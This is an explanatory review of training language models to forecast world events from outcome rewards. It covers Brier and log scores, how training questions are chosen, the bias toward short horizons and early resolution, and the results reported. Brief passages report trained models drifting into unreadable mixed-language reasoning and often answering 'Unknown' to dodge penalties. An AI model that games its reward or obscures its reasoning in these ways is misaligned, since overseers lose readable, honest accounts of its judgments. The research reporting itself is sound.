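# Training Language Models to Forecast on Short-Resolving Questions, and the Bias That Results

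## Forecasting questions and how forecasts are scored

Language-model forecasting is the use of large language models to estimate the probabilities of future events. The first systems used general-purpose models without training them to forecast. More recently, researchers have trained models for the task directly. The model gives a probability for an event, and a formula computes a reward from that probability and whether the event happened. Nearly all the questions used in this training resolve within weeks or months. Governments and foundations often want forecasts for ten or more years ahead, so it matters whether skill at short-range forecasting carries over to long-range questions, and which habits the training instils.

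A typical short-resolving question, from *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026), is whether the Trump administration would officially announce before 1 March 2026 that it was suspending or ending the 50% tariffs on imports from India. The model had to answer from news published up to 15 January, about six weeks before the deadline. Questions on Metaculus, a website where volunteers submit probabilities, can take much longer to resolve. *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* covers treaties that control or monitor AI development, with a separate forecast for each of several years. At one point the forecasts were 20% for 2030, 30% for 2035 and 37% for 2040. People planning around AI policy would like to know whether to trust the 2040 forecast, but they can't check it until then.

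Short questions like the one about tariffs are an appealing stand-in for long-range ones because they resolve within a quarter. Directly testing forecasts that reach ten years or more takes at least ten years per study, as Muehlhauser points out in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting* (2019). Short questions also require abilities that long ones plausibly need, such as finding a sensible base rate (how often events of this kind happen) and resisting a vivid news story. The Forecasting Research Institute would ideally use short-term skill to judge how reliable people are about the distant future, according to its article *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. But in its 2022 tournament, short-run accuracy was not associated with any particular view of long-run risks, so the assumption that short questions can stand in for long ones still needs evidence.

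### The parts of a question

A forecasting question needs resolution criteria, a forecast date and a closing date as well as its wording. In one question that Turtel and colleagues print in full, the model must forecast whether representatives of Russia and Ukraine will sign a formal ceasefire before 1 March 2026. The resolution criteria, the written rules for what counts as yes, require a written agreement intended to halt hostilities, signed by authorized representatives of both governments by 28 February. An informal understanding or a pause declared by only one side does not count. Official state sources or major international news outlets must confirm the agreement. The forecast date is 3 December 2025 and the question closes on 1 March, so the horizon, the time between forecast and resolution, is 88 days. The model also receives summaries of recent news articles, all published before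 the forecast date.

The resolver is the person, platform or model that applies the resolution criteria and records the answer. In this setup it is a fixed external system that uses evidence published after the forecast date. It has no access to the forecast or the model's reasoning, so a persuasive argument cannot influence the answer it records.

Resolution criteria matter when events turn out in a way the question writer did not expect. In *One Question, Two Tariffs*, Adler, who leads the question team at the forecasting firm Good Judgment, describes writing questions on whether the US Supreme Court would strike down tariffs that President Trump had imposed under an emergency-powers law. There were two sets of tariffs with different legal justifications, so Adler wrote a question for each. Polymarket, a betting site, ran a single contract on "Trump's tariffs". If the Court had upheld one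 set and struck down the other, one of Adler's questions would have resolved yes and the other no, but Polymarket would have had to decide what its contract meant. The Court treated both sets alike in its ruling on 20 February 2026, so the problem did not arise.

Long horizons make this harder. Muehlhauser quotes a forecast from 1964 that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Whether it came true depends on whether wide access means thousands of people or billions. A 1972 forecast that atmospheric CO2 would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is unambiguous. Even a precisely worded question can become unresolvable if the agency that publishes the relevant statistic stops doing so before the due date. The Metaculus treaty question could prove ambiguous, because between now and 2040 governments may sign agreements that monitor some part of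 AI development but don't look much like what people today would call an AI treaty.

### Judgmental and statistical forecasting

All of these examples belong to judgmental forecasting, in which a person or model weighs mixed evidence, much of it in words, and gives a probability for a distinct event. Statistical time-series forecasting extends a series of past numbers, such as monthly electricity demand. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) treats both as one formal problem, which is to predict something unobserved from the information available at the time. In practice, a time-series method has to beat established statistical models, whereas researchers compare a judgmental forecaster with crowds, prediction markets and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments.

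The distinction between judgmental and time-series forecasting matters because language models seem to help more with judgmental questions. One study that Xu and colleagues cite removed the language model from several hybrid time-series systems and found that accuracy stayed the same or improved. But some questions fit both categories. Another of Turtel and colleagues' examples, whether US consumer prices will show a yearly rise of at least 4% in the March 2026 figures, is a time-series problem phrased as an event. In one tally of ForecastBench, a widely used test of forecasting models, 3,220 of 6,402 questions came from a database of armed conflicts. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes the templates behind such questions as close to time-series prediction. A model can therefore get a good average score on a mixed set largely by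 extrapolating numbers, which is of limited help with questions about an unprecedented treaty.

### The Brier score and the log score

The resolver records the outcome y as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The Brier score is then the squared difference between the forecast p and the outcome, (p − y)², and lower is better. It takes its name from Brier (1950), *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.3² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not.

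The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Higher is better, and the best possible score is zero. The same forecast of 0.7 earns ln 0.7 ≈ −0.36 if the event happens and ln 0.3 ≈ −1.20 if it does not. The two scores part company at the extremes:

| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, event does not happen | Log, event happens | Log, event does not happen |
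|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | −0.36 | −1.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | −0.11 | −2.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −4.61 |

The worst possible Brier score is 1. The log score has no lower limit, so a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens scores minus infinity. To keep training stable, Turtel and colleagues clip every forecast to between 0.001 and 0.999, so the worst possible log score is about −6.9.

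### Why honest reporting scores best

Both scores are proper, which makes them usable as training targets. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a scoring rule as proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the distribution they believe, and strictly proper if no other report does as well.

For the Brier score the proof takes one line. Let q be the true probability of the event and p the forecaster's report. With probability q the event happens and the cost is (1 − p)². Otherwise the cost is p². The expected score is therefore

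q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The term q(1 − q) is the uncertainty of the event and does not depend on the report p. The term (p − q)² is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so the true probability q is the only best report. For the log score, the expected value is q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope, q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), is zero only at p = q, and the curve bends downwards, so q is again the only best report.

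Some simple scores lack this property. One is a penalty equal to the distance between forecast and outcome. If q = 0.7, an honest forecast of 0.7 has an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, while a forecast of 1 has an average penalty of only 0.3, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Accuracy, the share of forecasts on the right side of 50%, has a related defect because it treats forecasts of 0.51 and 0.99 the same.

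The scoringrules manual, *The theory of proper scoring rules*, states the usual conclusion that proper scores discourage hedging, but the penalty for hedging is small. If the true probability is 0.7, reporting 0.6 raises the expected Brier score by only 0.01, while the score of a 0.7 forecast differs by 0.4 depending on whether the event happens. A forecaster who says 0.7 on such events needs around 340 independent questions before the expected advantage over one who says 0.6 reaches twice its standard error. In the Supreme Court case, Good Judgment's forecasters gave a probability of around 80% in early February, and Polymarket's prices implied one in the mid-70s. Their Brier scores are 0.04 and roughly 0.06, and one ruling is almost no evidence of who forecasts better.

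The derivation also assumes that the recorded outcome is correct and that the forecaster cares about the average score. Someone who mainly wants to win a contest has different incentives.

### Calibration and discrimination

An average score reflects both calibration and discrimination. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so about 70% of the events given a 70% probability should happen. It is commonly summarized by the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts forecasts into bins (usually ten), takes the gap in each bin between the average forecast and the share of events that happened, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of forecasts. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. It is usually measured by AUC-ROC, the chance that a randomly chosen event that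 happened received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen one that did not, with ties counting half. Guessing gives an AUC-ROC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

Paleka and colleagues show how far apart these can come. Picture a conclave of 100 cardinals and 100 questions, one for each cardinal, on whether he will become pope. The first forecaster gives everyone 1%. One in a hundred is elected, so the calibration is perfect, and the forecasts are useless to anybody who wants to know who the next pope will be. Another forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to each of the remaining 95. Now one event in five happens among the 10% forecasts and none among the 0.5% forecasts, so the calibration is worse. Putting both sets of forecasts through the formulas gives:

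| Measure | 1% for everyone | Five front-runners at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| ECE (lower is better) | 0 | 0.0098 |
| AUC-ROC (higher is better) | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.0099 | 0.0085 |
| Log score (higher is better) | −0.056 | −0.032 |

The informative forecaster does better on both proper scores, by a wide margin on the log score, but the one who did no work has a better ECE. A low ECE alone is therefore weak evidence of forecasting skill, especially on rare events, where a forecaster can always predict the base rate.

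Skill at forecasting rare events can improve an average Brier score only slightly. A forecaster who always gives the correct base rate b expects to score b(1 − b), which is 0.25 for even odds and 0.0475 for events that happen 5% of the time. Paleka and colleagues consider a test with 50 questions of each sort. A forecaster with perfect foresight on the rare events and no skill on the coin-flips averages about 0.125. One with no skill on the rare events who improves the coin-flips from 0.25 to 0.15 averages about 0.1 and looks clearly better. This is a problem for decade-scale questions, many of which concern rare events such as great-power wars. The base rate also matters for interpreting any reported score. In Turtel and colleagues' test set, 28.5% of questions resolved yes, so a constant forecast of 28.5% would score about 0.204. Their trained models improved on this with scores of 0.165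 to 0.173, where a perfect forecaster would score 0.

### What training does to a language model

A language model is a mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for each possible next word or word-fragment. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, developers adjust the weights until the model predicts a huge collection of text well. The text ends around a certain date, the knowledge cutoff, which later limits how long a training question's horizon can be. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a narrower task, often by changing only a small set of added weights. In its simplest form, developers supply example answers and adjust the weights to make those answers more likely. This works badly for forecasting because nobody can write down the ideal answer to the ceasefire question, and the outcome gives only a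 yes or a no.

Reinforcement learning needs only a score for each answer. The model produces several answers to the same question, called rollouts, each with its own reasoning and final probability. The training program scores every rollout against the real outcome and adjusts the weights to make the reasoning and forecasts in the better-scoring ones more likely. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), "better" means better than the other rollouts for the same question. Suppose four rollouts end in 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the event happens. With the Brier score made negative so that higher is better, the rewards are −0.64, −0.36, −0.16 and −0.04, with an average of −0.30. Turtel and colleagues use a variant that weights each rollout by its reward minus that average, so the 0.8 gets +0.26 and the 0.2 gets −0.34. If the event had not happened, the 0.2 would have received the +0.26.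 Each question therefore pushes the model's forecast towards 0 or 1, whatever the true probability was, and the model can learn a calibrated forecast of 0.7 only from the combined effect of many similar questions. The reward depends only on the final probability and the outcome, so a careful argument and a lucky guess that end in the same number receive the same credit.

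## How training questions are selected, and how long questions drop out

A forecast can be scored only once the question's outcome is recorded, and a question doesn't train forecasting if the model already knows the answer. Training questions must therefore open after the model's knowledge cutoff and resolve before training starts, so their horizons can't be longer than the gap between those two dates.

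### How wide the window is

*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model released on 28 July 2025, using forecast dates over seven months, from 1 August 2025 to 28 February 2026. The forecasting company Mantic could use a longer period because its model has an earlier knowledge cutoff. Its guest post for Thinking Machines, *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, describes a set of about 10,000 questions from August 2024 to December 2025. The table below also includes two training sets written from news articles. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) used articles published before each forecast date, and *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used articles that reported the outcome.

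| Training set | Questions | Period covered | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, *Future-as-Label* | 5,120 | July 2024 to January 2025 | 7 months |
| Chandak and colleagues | 52,183 | January 2024 to April 2025 | 16 months |
| Mantic | about 10,000 | August 2024 to December 2025 | 17 months |
| Ye and colleagues | 1,028 | August 2025 to February 2026 | 7 months |

Actual horizons are much shorter than these windows allow. They range from days to several weeks in *Future-as-Label*, and from 7 to 90 days in the later comparison of scoring rules by Turtel and colleagues, which draws on news from July 2024 to January 2026. One reason is that longer questions have fewer possible start dates. In a 17-month window, a three-month question can start at any time in the first 14 months, but a twelve-month question has to start in the first five. The twelve-month questions would also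 overlap heavily, so a single surprise, such as an election result, could decide many of them at once.

The start of the window is uncertain because a model may know about events after its stated cutoff. Paleka and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, which has a stated cutoff of October 2023, about a 2023 meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi. It replied that it knew of no such meeting, but when the prompt said its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. The press had discussed a possible visit in October, so the model may have guessed. Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a buffer of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using the model's release date, since its weights cannot contain anything later. Ye and colleagues used the release date, starting four days after it. Chandak and colleagues took more of a risk. Their model, Qwen3, has no official cutoff and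 was released in April 2025, when the training period ended. They relied on the model usually treating 2024 as the future. If it did know some of the outcomes, training on those questions rewarded it for remembering them.

The window also moves with each new model. A question from autumn 2024 was usable for Mantic but would be unsafe for the model in *AlphaBet*, whose training data may include the answer. Paleka and colleagues found that cutoffs are getting closer to release dates while developers replace models faster, so the period available for backtesting is shrinking. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists the cutoff among the three main difficulties of training forecasters because it rules out so much data. A model trained only on old text would have a far wider window, but these projects all start from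 recent general-purpose models.

### Prediction markets and tournament platforms

Prediction markets are the most convenient source of questions because they record each question's price history and outcome. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) took 10,000 questions from Polymarket for *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. For each, they picked a random forecast date between the question's opening and its scheduled close, and gave the model news headlines from before that date. Ye and colleagues also used Polymarket but asked for forecasts on several dates per event, which turned 1,028 events into 3,965 training tasks. The extra dates let the model see how evidence builds up, but they do not extend the longest horizon.

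Prediction market users ask about what they like to bet on. Of the 914 Polymarket questions in ForecastBench, 468 (51%) are about sports and only 15 are about science and technology. On Manifold, where people bet play money, 41% of the questions fall under "other". Users there can ask whether they will go to the gym today. To remove such questions, researchers often drop those that attracted few forecasters. Paleka and colleagues found that this filter also removes many reasonable questions, especially ones that resolve quickly, so it selects slightly against short horizons.

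Metaculus, which runs forecasting tournaments, has a different mix, with 24% of its ForecastBench questions on science and technology and 2% on sports. It also hosts long-range questions like the one about AI treaties, but these have no outcome to train on yet.

Platforms also differ in how often their questions resolve yes. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 30% of yes/no questions on Metaculus have historically resolved yes. The rate was 18.8% in the site's tournament for forecasting bots in the first quarter of 2025. According to the Thinking Machines post, a forecaster who gave 18.8% to every question in the next quarter's tournament would have scored 22.3 points, on a scale where always saying 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. A model can therefore earn a good deal of reward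 by learning how often a platform's questions resolve yes, without learning anything about the events.

### Questions that models write from the news

Platforms have too few questions for large training runs, so developers now have language models write them. Bosse and colleagues, who work at the forecasting company FutureSearch, built one of the most carefully checked pipelines. They designed it for testing forecasters, but Mantic describes its training pipeline as similar. It works as follows:

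1. The pipeline starts from 2,500 "seeds", which are texts that suggest a subject. Of these, 2,000 were news articles and 500 were the reasoning behind revenue forecasts for large US companies.
2. A model with web access drafts one to seven rough questions per seed, and another adds precise resolution criteria. This produced 14,073 questions.
3. Separate models rate each question for quality, ambiguity and whether a model could resolve it later. A question needs the top rating on all three.
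4. A final step removes duplicates, which left 1,499 questions, about 11% of the drafts.

Outside experts then rated a sample of 149 questions. They accepted 75%, rejected 17% as trivial or uninteresting and rejected 8% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. Another expert resolved 100 questions by hand, found a few wrongly recorded answers and judged that three questions had no valid answer and should be annulled. Bosse and colleagues estimate from this that 3.9% of their questions need annulling, compared with about 8% on Metaculus. The 95% interval for their estimate is 1.1% to 8.4%, which includes the Metaculus figure, so the claim to have beaten human question writers is weak.

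The topics follow the news. Regulation and policy make up 22.5% of the set, court cases 10% and diplomacy over the Gaza war 8%. The paper acknowledges that science and technology get less attention. Overall, 29.1% of the questions resolved yes, close to the 27.0% in the training set that Turtel and colleagues used to compare scoring rules.

So many questions resolve no partly because their deadlines are short. Bosse and colleagues noticed that many questions asked whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months. Almost all of these resolved no, because bodies such as the EU work slowly. A model trained on such questions could learn that announced plans rarely happen. That rule works well for three-month deadlines, but many of the same plans may go through over ten years.

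The pipeline in *Future-as-Label* has fewer stages. It freezes the collection of news articles at the forecast date, leaves out any article without a clear timestamp, and has a model write a yes/no question about an event that should resolve later. A separate model then looks for the outcome in later articles, and the pipeline discards the question if that model cannot establish the outcome with high confidence. This check may also skew the answers toward yes, because it probably removes more obscure no answers than obscure yes answers. Bosse and colleagues found that outcomes were hardest to confirm when an event had not happened and few people would have reported it if it had, as with the question of whether the US Treasury had added at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list.

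### Questions written after the event

In both of these pipelines, the question writer does not know the outcome. An easier method is to start from an article that reports an event and write a question whose answer is that event. A developer can then collect years' worth of questions in a few days, but the questions cover only events that happened and that journalists thought worth reporting.

For example, one question in a dataset by Dai and colleagues asks whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have asked this beforehand, and a sensible forecaster would have given it a probability near zero, but it resolved yes. Paleka and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of the dataset's questions are this specific, though they note that the judgement is subjective. The bias also removes reasonable questions.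 In 2024, someone could have asked what a company's revenue would be in the third quarter of 2025. If the company shut down early in 2025, the right answer was zero, but few articles mention the company after that, so the question never gets written. Some teams balance the yes and no answers by adding altered copies of their questions that resolve the other way, but the questions remain oddly specific.

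Chandak and colleagues took this route on a large scale, turning news reports into questions about what they reported, such as who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. For the training set, which ends in April 2025, a model produced 744,963 candidate questions from 248,321 articles. A second model rejected 60% of the candidates, most often because the article did not clearly settle the answer, and then chose the best question from each article. More than 40% of the chosen questions contained the answer in their text. The pipeline rewrote or dropped these, then removed questions with numerical answers and those that resolved before 2024. This left 52,183 questions, or 7% of the candidates.

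These filters deal with leaked answers and poor wording, but every answer still comes from an article. If Ukraine's parliament had failed to agree on a prime minister, there would have been no name to extract and probably no question. A model trained this way gets practice at predicting who or what, but much less at judging whether anything will happen at all. That judgement is central to many decade-scale questions, such as whether the US and China will ever join an AI treaty.

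### Questions that resolve early

Training a model only on questions that have already resolved can mislead it, even if the questions were written long before the events. Suppose a platform opens 100 questions at the start of 2026, each asking whether a particular event will happen before 2036. Each event has a 20% chance of happening, spread evenly over the ten years, so about two happen each year. A question resolves as soon as its event happens, and otherwise stays open until the deadline.

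| Developer collects resolved questions after | Resolved yes | Resolved no | Share yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 | 0 | 100% |
| 5 years | 10 | 0 | 100% |
| 9 years | 18 | 0 | 100% |
| 10 years | 20 | 80 | 20% |

Until the deadline, the developer sees only yes answers. A strictly proper scoring rule does not correct this, because it rewards the probabilities that are correct for the training set, which here means answering 100% to any question with a distant deadline. If the model gave the same answer to new ten-year questions with a 20% chance of resolving yes, its expected Brier score would be 0.8, compared with 0.16 for a forecast of 20%.

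The overall yes rate may not show the problem. If the developer adds 100 one-year questions that also have a 20% chance each of resolving yes, about 20 resolve yes and 80 resolve no. After one year, the combined set has 102 questions, of which about 22 resolved yes. That is 21.6%, close to the expected 20%, even though both ten-year questions in the set resolved yes.

The bias is reversed when a question can resolve early only as no. In 2021 someone might have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so anyone who finds the question in a set of questions resolved by 2025 can deduce that the answer is no.

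Paleka and colleagues found such questions in existing datasets. Halawi and colleagues had collected questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, including one on whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036. At least 3.8% of their questions had resolved early, as had at least 10% of those in a dataset by Tao and colleagues. A question with a deadline after the collection date could be in these datasets only if it had resolved early, so the answers to these questions don't show how often such events happen.

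### How the repair removes long questions

The standard fix is to keep a question only if it was originally due to close by the time the developer collected the data, so that it could have resolved either yes or no by then. Turtel and colleagues did this for their Polymarket test set in 2025, as one of several precautions they did not take for the training set. Paleka and colleagues recommend a slightly more general rule, which is to keep only questions for which the developer could have verified every possible answer by the time of the test.

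After one year, the repair drops all 100 questions above, both the two that resolved yes and the 98 still open. It also drops any ten-year question in current training sets. One that opened in August 2024, at the start of Mantic's window, would have a deadline of August 2034. The developer has to choose between including long questions with biased answers and having an unbiased set without them. Changing the deadline from 2036 to the end of 2026 would make both answers possible, but the question would then be short.

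Pipelines that write their own questions usually limit the time horizon at the start. Bosse and colleagues instructed their models to write questions that would resolve between 15 October and 31 December 2025, at most about three months after writing. They list timely resolution as a primary quality of a good question and varied time horizons as a secondary one. A fifth of their source material consisted of 500 revenue forecasts for 2030 and 2035, but every question generated from it had to resolve by the end of 2025. They also list a base rate that is not extreme as a primary quality, which counts against the kind of rare events that long-range planners worry about.

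Training on live questions does not solve the problem either. *FutureWorld* (2026) is a training environment that rewards a model based on real-world outcomes of questions that are still open when it answers, so it cannot have memorized them. But a question about whether something will happen before a given date can resolve yes on any day and can resolve no only at the deadline, so a system that trained on each answer as it arrived would train on the yes answers first. To avoid this, a developer has to wait until the deadline, even if it is ten years away.

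Mantic's model answers a question by describing a probability curve for when the event will next happen, and the curve can extend years ahead. A tool then reads off the curve's probability at the question's deadline, and the reward depends only on that probability. The model may be producing ten-year forecasts on every training question, but training doesn't correct them.

### Training in date order

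Paleka and colleagues argue that the order of the training questions can shorten the horizon further. Each update to the weights can retain information about an outcome, so a model that has just trained on who won an election has a strong hint about an earlier question on who won the primaries. Sorting the questions by date prevents this, but by the time the model reaches a question that resolves in June 2025, it has trained on outcomes up to May. Even if the question's forecast date is six months earlier, the model is practising a forecast from May to June. They conclude that date-ordered training teaches only shorter horizons.

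How serious this is depends on how much news a model absorbs from its rewards, which can be a lot if it sees questions repeatedly. Turtel and colleagues showed their model each question once, in date order, because further passes led to severe overfitting in which the model in effect learned the future. A model may absorb little in a single pass. Chandak and colleagues found no notable difference between training in order of resolution date and training in random order, which is some evidence that neither the leak nor the shortened horizon matters much in practice. However, they tested on 207 questions from July 2025, with news available up to a month before each resolution. The two orderings could produce equally good forecasts a month ahead and still differ at six months or a year, where Paleka and colleagues' argument predicts a loss.

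## How a model is trained on outcomes, and what it gains

Once the questions are ready, training repeats one short step many times. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues used 32 questions with their news articles in each step, and the model produced four rollouts per question. The model chooses its words partly at random, so its reasoning and final probability could differ between rollouts. The training program then scored and compared the four rollouts as described earlier. One pass through the 5,120 questions takes 160 steps.

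### One question, four rollouts

Suppose the four rollouts for a question end in forecasts of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7, and the reward is the negative Brier score. If the event happens, the rewards are −0.64, −0.36, −0.25 and −0.09, with an average of −0.335. A rollout's advantage is its reward minus this average, and it sets how strongly the program reinforces or discourages every word of the rollout. If the event does not happen, the rewards are −0.04, −0.16, −0.25 and −0.49, with an average of −0.235, so the program reinforces the rollouts ending in 0.2 and 0.4 and discourages the other two, the reverse of the first case.

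| Forecast | Advantage if the event happens | Advantage if it does not | Average if 4 in 10 such events happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.305 | +0.195 | −0.005 |
| 0.4 | −0.025 | +0.075 | +0.035 |
| 0.5 | +0.085 | −0.015 | +0.025 |
| 0.7 | +0.245 | −0.255 | −0.055 |

Suppose the true probability is 0.4. The honest forecast does best only in the last column, which averages over many questions of the same kind. The model is never given that average, but similar questions prompt similar reasoning, so their training updates act on the same weights and largely cancel, leaving a small net change towards 0.4.

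That net push is small compared with the noise. When the event happens, the 0.5 rollout gets 0.11 more than the 0.4 rollout, and when it doesn't, the 0.4 rollout gets 0.09 more. The 0.4 rollout averages only 0.01 more per question, and it takes about 380 independent questions for this lead to reach twice its standard error. Sampling more rollouts per question doesn't reduce this noise, because they all share one outcome.

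Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, measured how much noisy outcomes hinder training, using school maths problems in place of real events. Levy kept only problems with answers between 25 and 75 and trained three copies of a small model. The first copy earned more reward the closer it came to the correct answer. The second was scored against a random outcome, with the correct answer treated as a probability. If the answer was 60, the copy had a 60% chance of being scored against 100 and was otherwise scored against 0. The third earned reward only for using the right format. After 512 examples, the first copy gave the correct answer about 75% of the time, the second about 65% and the third about 67.5%. At this scale, training on random outcomes was no better than rewarding format alone. Levy later acknowledged that the thesis's version of GRPO divides rewards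 by their spread, which harms calibration and weakens the results for outcome rewards.

Levy scored forecasts against the current market price instead of the outcome, which removes the randomness of individual outcomes. After training on the 512 Polymarket questions with the most trading, models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights agreed with market prices more closely than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. But this test measures only agreement with the market, so a model can do no better than reproduce the price. The other projects in this section kept real outcomes as the reward and mostly relied on having more questions.

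### Training by imitation and by preference

Before researchers used reinforcement learning, they trained forecasters by imitation. Halawi and colleagues sampled several answers to each question, selected those whose forecasts scored well against the outcome, and fine-tuned the model on them as if they were expert examples. According to Chandak and colleagues, the selected reasoning had to beat the market's forecast. This filter lets some lucky answers through. If the market's forecast is 60%, an answer of 95% beats it whenever the event happens and becomes a training example. When the event does not happen, the filter discards the answer, so the model gets no signal that 95% was too high.

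Turtel and colleagues then tried Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely and the other less likely. They had a model produce pairs of forecasts for the same question and preferred the one closer to the outcome. This improved the accuracy of two 14-billion-weight models. But DPO trained this way uses only which forecast was closer, not by how much. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening, and the two forecasts are 0.5 and 0.9. The 0.9 forecast is preferred six times in ten, although its expected Brier score is 0.33, worse than the 0.25 for the 0.5 forecast. Outcome rewards avoid this problem because they depend on the size of each error.

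### Outcome rewards on prediction-market questions

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel and colleagues compared several of these methods on a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 14 billion weights. They trained it with DPO, standard GRPO, GRPO without the division by the spread of rewards, and ReMax, a related method that subtracts a learned estimate of the reward instead of the group's average. The reward was the negative Brier score, and an answer with no readable probability received −1, the worst possible reward.

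After training on 10,000 Polymarket questions, the ReMax version was the most accurate, with a Brier score of 0.199. Turtel and colleagues then mixed in about 100,000 automatically generated questions and took the median of seven answers, which lowered the score to 0.190. They tested on 1,265 later Polymarket questions and compared the results with the untrained model, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and the market price at the time of each forecast.

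| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained 14B model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| ReMax, median of seven answers | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The trained model beat o1, which was probably 10 to 100 times larger. Its lead of 0.011 is statistically significant at the 5% level, but the GRPO version's lead of 0.010 is not. Most of the improvement over the untrained model came from the first 10,000 questions, and using ten times as much data and taking the median added only 0.009. Taking the median probably contributed little of that. In *Future-as-Label*, taking the median of seven answers from an untrained model improved its Brier score on one test, from 0.247 to 0.239, and worsened it on another, from 0.243 to 0.248.

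An outcome reward depends only on the final number, so it doesn't encourage the model to keep its reasoning readable. In one run, the model began switching between English and Chinese mid-sentence and leaving out words. Turtel and colleagues added penalties for foreign-language passages, strings of nonsense and missing explanations, which reduced these problems but did not eliminate them. Their best models were therefore trained on a judgement of their writing as well as on outcomes.

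### How much the starting point matters

The improvement in *Future-as-Label* looks much larger. Turtel and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, using the log score as the reward. On 293 Metaculus questions, the model's Brier score fell from 0.247 to 0.179 and its ECE from 0.22 to 0.10. Qwen3-235B, which is about seven times larger but did not receive this training, had a Brier score of 0.211.

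The starting model, however, had an average log score of −0.721, worse than the −0.693 it would have earned by answering 50% to every question. Historically, about 30% of yes/no questions on Metaculus have resolved yes. If that share holds for these 293 questions, a forecaster who always said 30% would have a Brier score of 0.21. Just over half of the improvement in Brier score could then come from learning that most of the events in such questions don't happen. The rest, from 0.21 to 0.179, would require judging which events were more likely than others.

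Mantic started with a better forecaster, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. Mantic's post for Thinking Machines describes training it with eight rollouts per question. Search agents researched each question beforehand and put a summary in the prompt. Training was less stable with the log score, possibly because a single badly wrong forecast can receive an extremely low score, so Mantic used the Brier score as the reward.

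Training raised gpt-oss-120b's average score from 38.6 to 45.8 on a Metaculus tournament for forecasting bots from the second quarter of 2025, measured on the 100-point baseline scale described earlier. Converting these rescaled log scores back into probabilities shows that the untrained model typically gave about 65% to the actual outcome, and the trained model about 69%. By the same measure, always forecasting the previous tournament's yes rate gives about 58%. The untrained model was therefore already well ahead of the base rate, and the gain from training was modest, but it put gpt-oss-120b marginally above Gemini 3 Pro, the best general-purpose model in the comparison.

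The prepared research mattered more than the training. Without that research and the tool that turns the model's probability curve into a forecast, gpt-oss-120b gained only 3 points from training. It never reached the score that the model with both had before training.

### Rewarding the answer as well as the probability

Yes/no questions make noisy training data partly because bad reasoning often gives the right answer. Chandak and colleagues therefore trained on open-ended questions, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister, where lucky guesses are much rarer. Their model, OpenForecaster-8B, gives an answer and a probability c that the answer is correct. Under a version of the Brier score, a right answer scores 1 − (1 − c)² and a wrong one scores −c², so an answer given with zero confidence always scores 0.

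This reward alone gives the model little reason to try hard questions. If its best guess has a 10% chance of being right and it states 10%, it gets 0.19 when right and loses 0.01 when wrong, an average gain of only 0.01. Answering "Unknown" with zero confidence gets 0, which is almost as good. Chandak and colleagues found that a model trained this way answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. When they added a full point for a correct answer, the average reward for the 10% guess rose to 0.11, and the share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%. The extra point doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so the model still does best by stating its true confidence. Rewarding only correct answers made the probabilities so poor that the model scored below zero, worse than if it had always stated zero confidence.

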